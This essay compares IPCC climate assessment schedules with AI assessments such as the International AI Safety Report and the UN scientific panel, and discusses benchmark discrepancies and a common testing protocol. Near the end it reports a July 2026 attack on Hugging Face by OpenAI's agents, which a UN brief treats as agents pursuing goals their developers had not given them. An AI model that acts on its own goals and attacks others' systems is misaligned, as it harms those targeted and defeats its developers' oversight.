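According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Saudi Arabia, India and Russia were among the countries that wanted the second and third reports in 2029. They argue that a compressed schedule would overburden reviewers, governments and experts, and that the IPCC should remain independent. The least developed countries reply that late reports would be less useful to the stocktake. These countries have some of the smallest delegations, so their support for the earlier dates weakens the workload argument.

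The argument has some substance, though. Lindsey Fielder-Cook of the Quaker UN Office, who observed the 2025 talks in Lima, said that the blocking governments had "serious and genuine concerns" about how climate modelling treats fairness between countries. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), she also said she suspected that some of their other objections hid reasons they would not give in public.

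In early December 2026 governments met online and agreed on a disputed budget for 2027, but put off the decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had told Carbon Brief in April that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

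Authors have continued without a timetable. After the Addis Ababa meeting, nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter promising to keep working, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

All four options put the physical science report, which relies most on CMIP, in April or May 2028. For the 2021 report, the cut-off for journals to accept papers was about six months before governments approved the summary. The same gap would put the next cut-off in October or November 2027. Researchers would then have about 17 months after the archive's opening to CMIP7 data in June 2026, compared with 32 months between the first CMIP6 data and the 2021 report's cut-off. The later dates for the other two reports would help researchers who study crops or floods, because they can't start their main simulations until the climate projections are ready.

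### The International AI Safety Report

The closest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments backed the idea at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report aims to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI's abilities, its risks and ways to manage them, without recommending policies.

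According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the report's advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the United Nations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. The report's rules require the writers to explain where experts disagree and why. Governments advise the writers, who decide on the content without line-by-line approval.

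Governments do not have to agree on the report's wording, which makes it much faster to produce than an IPCC assessment but leaves them less committed to its findings. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025, between the full editions.

The report's authors have no common archive to draw on, so they cite whatever tests exist. Four claims from the second edition show the range:

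| Claim | Who ran the test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with its own system | Same problems, different graders |
| AI agents can reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | METR | Similar method for every model |
| AI systems found 77% of the flaws in a software security competition | DARPA, the US defence research agency | Same software for every team |
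| Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | Each developer | Different tests and thresholds |

Two of the four claims rest on developers' own tests. Four claims are a small sample, and the share could differ across the whole report, but they include some of its most important evidence. The Olympiad result is the stronger of the two developer-tested claims. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its proofs, and the competition's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. Neither company published how much computing power it had used.

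The claim about biological weapons is harder to interpret. Suppose one company reports a possible danger when its AI model answers half of a set of laboratory questions correctly, and another waits until its model answers 80%. The first will report sooner, even if its model knows less, and a reader might conclude that the more cautious company had built the more dangerous model.

### A result that a common protocol would have changed

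The first International AI Safety Report shows what a common protocol could have added. Writing finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note about these results before the report came out at the end of January 2025.

One of the announced results was a score above 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and found that it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems in its own test. ARC Prize tested both the early and released versions on its first set of puzzles. The early one scored 76%, and the released one scored 53% at a medium reasoning setting.

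OpenAI had not necessarily exaggerated. The early results came from an experimental version using a great deal of computing, and the later ones showed what customers got. With a common protocol, Bengio could have reported the version, harness and computing budget behind each score, along with a second score at a standard budget, which would probably have shown a smaller jump over earlier models. Policymakers need the higher score to see what may soon be widely available, and the lower one to judge the products people can already use.

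### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in 2025, with 40 members from around the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and its members, not governments, decide on the report's content.

The panel runs no tests of its own. Its main evidence on capabilities comes from groups outside the leading developers:

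| Measure in the report | Source |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions: best score up from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI |
| FrontierMath: best score up from 19% to 88% | Epoch AI |
| Length of task that AI agents can complete | METR |

This evidence is better than company announcements because each group tests many models by similar methods. But a fault in a group's test affects the report too. The panel's chart of FrontierMath scores ends in spring 2026. In June, Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so the chart was out of date before the report came out.

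The panel also writes that AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its only reference is a blog post about Google by the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Companies may count AI-written code differently, for example by including or excluding code that programmers later edit, so one company's figure is weak evidence about the others.

The panel also cites the International AI Safety Report several times, and Bengio leads both bodies. If the two reports agree, that should not count as two independent confirmations.

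In a United Nations press release, the envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called the realities set out in the report "independently verified". The report is more guarded, noting that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety testing methods and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Without rigorous outside assessment, it says, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

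The panel has since published a shorter brief on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief treats the attack as a documented case of AI agents pursuing a goal that their developers had not given them. A single incident can show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether other companies' agents are less prone to it. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

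### Whether the evidence would be too old

Some people would object that an AI assessment tied to a fixed phase of testing would be out of date on publication. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report supports this objection, since it missed o3 even though it was published only eight weeks after writing ended. If it had first waited for a year-long programme of common tests, it would have missed several more models.

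Climate reports also go out of date, so since 2023 a group led by Piers Forster has updated some of the IPCC's main figures every year, using methods close to those of the 2021 report. It estimated human-caused warming at 1.36°C for 2024. The IPCC's figure was 1.07°C, and the increase is mainly due to continued warming since the 2010s rather than a change in method. If AI developers published their models' answers in one format, the team producing an AI report could publish the code for each chart and rerun it whenever a new model appeared. This would keep the charts current, though the text would still describe the older models.

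Old results also become outdated at different rates. The UN panel treats older scores on tests of AI research skills as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for abilities, since next year's best AI models will probably be at least as capable as this year's. Old safety results can't be treated as a floor, because a new model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than older ones.

A fixed phase would be most useful for questions about the tests themselves. Researchers could check whether developers' scores match those of outside testers, how much a different harness changes the results, and whether models that do badly on a safety test cause more incidents after release. Answering these questions would require testing many models under the same conditions, and the answers would probably hold for longer than any ranking.

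An AI assessment should therefore draw on an archive that is always open, with a published cut-off date, instead of waiting for a phase of testing to end.
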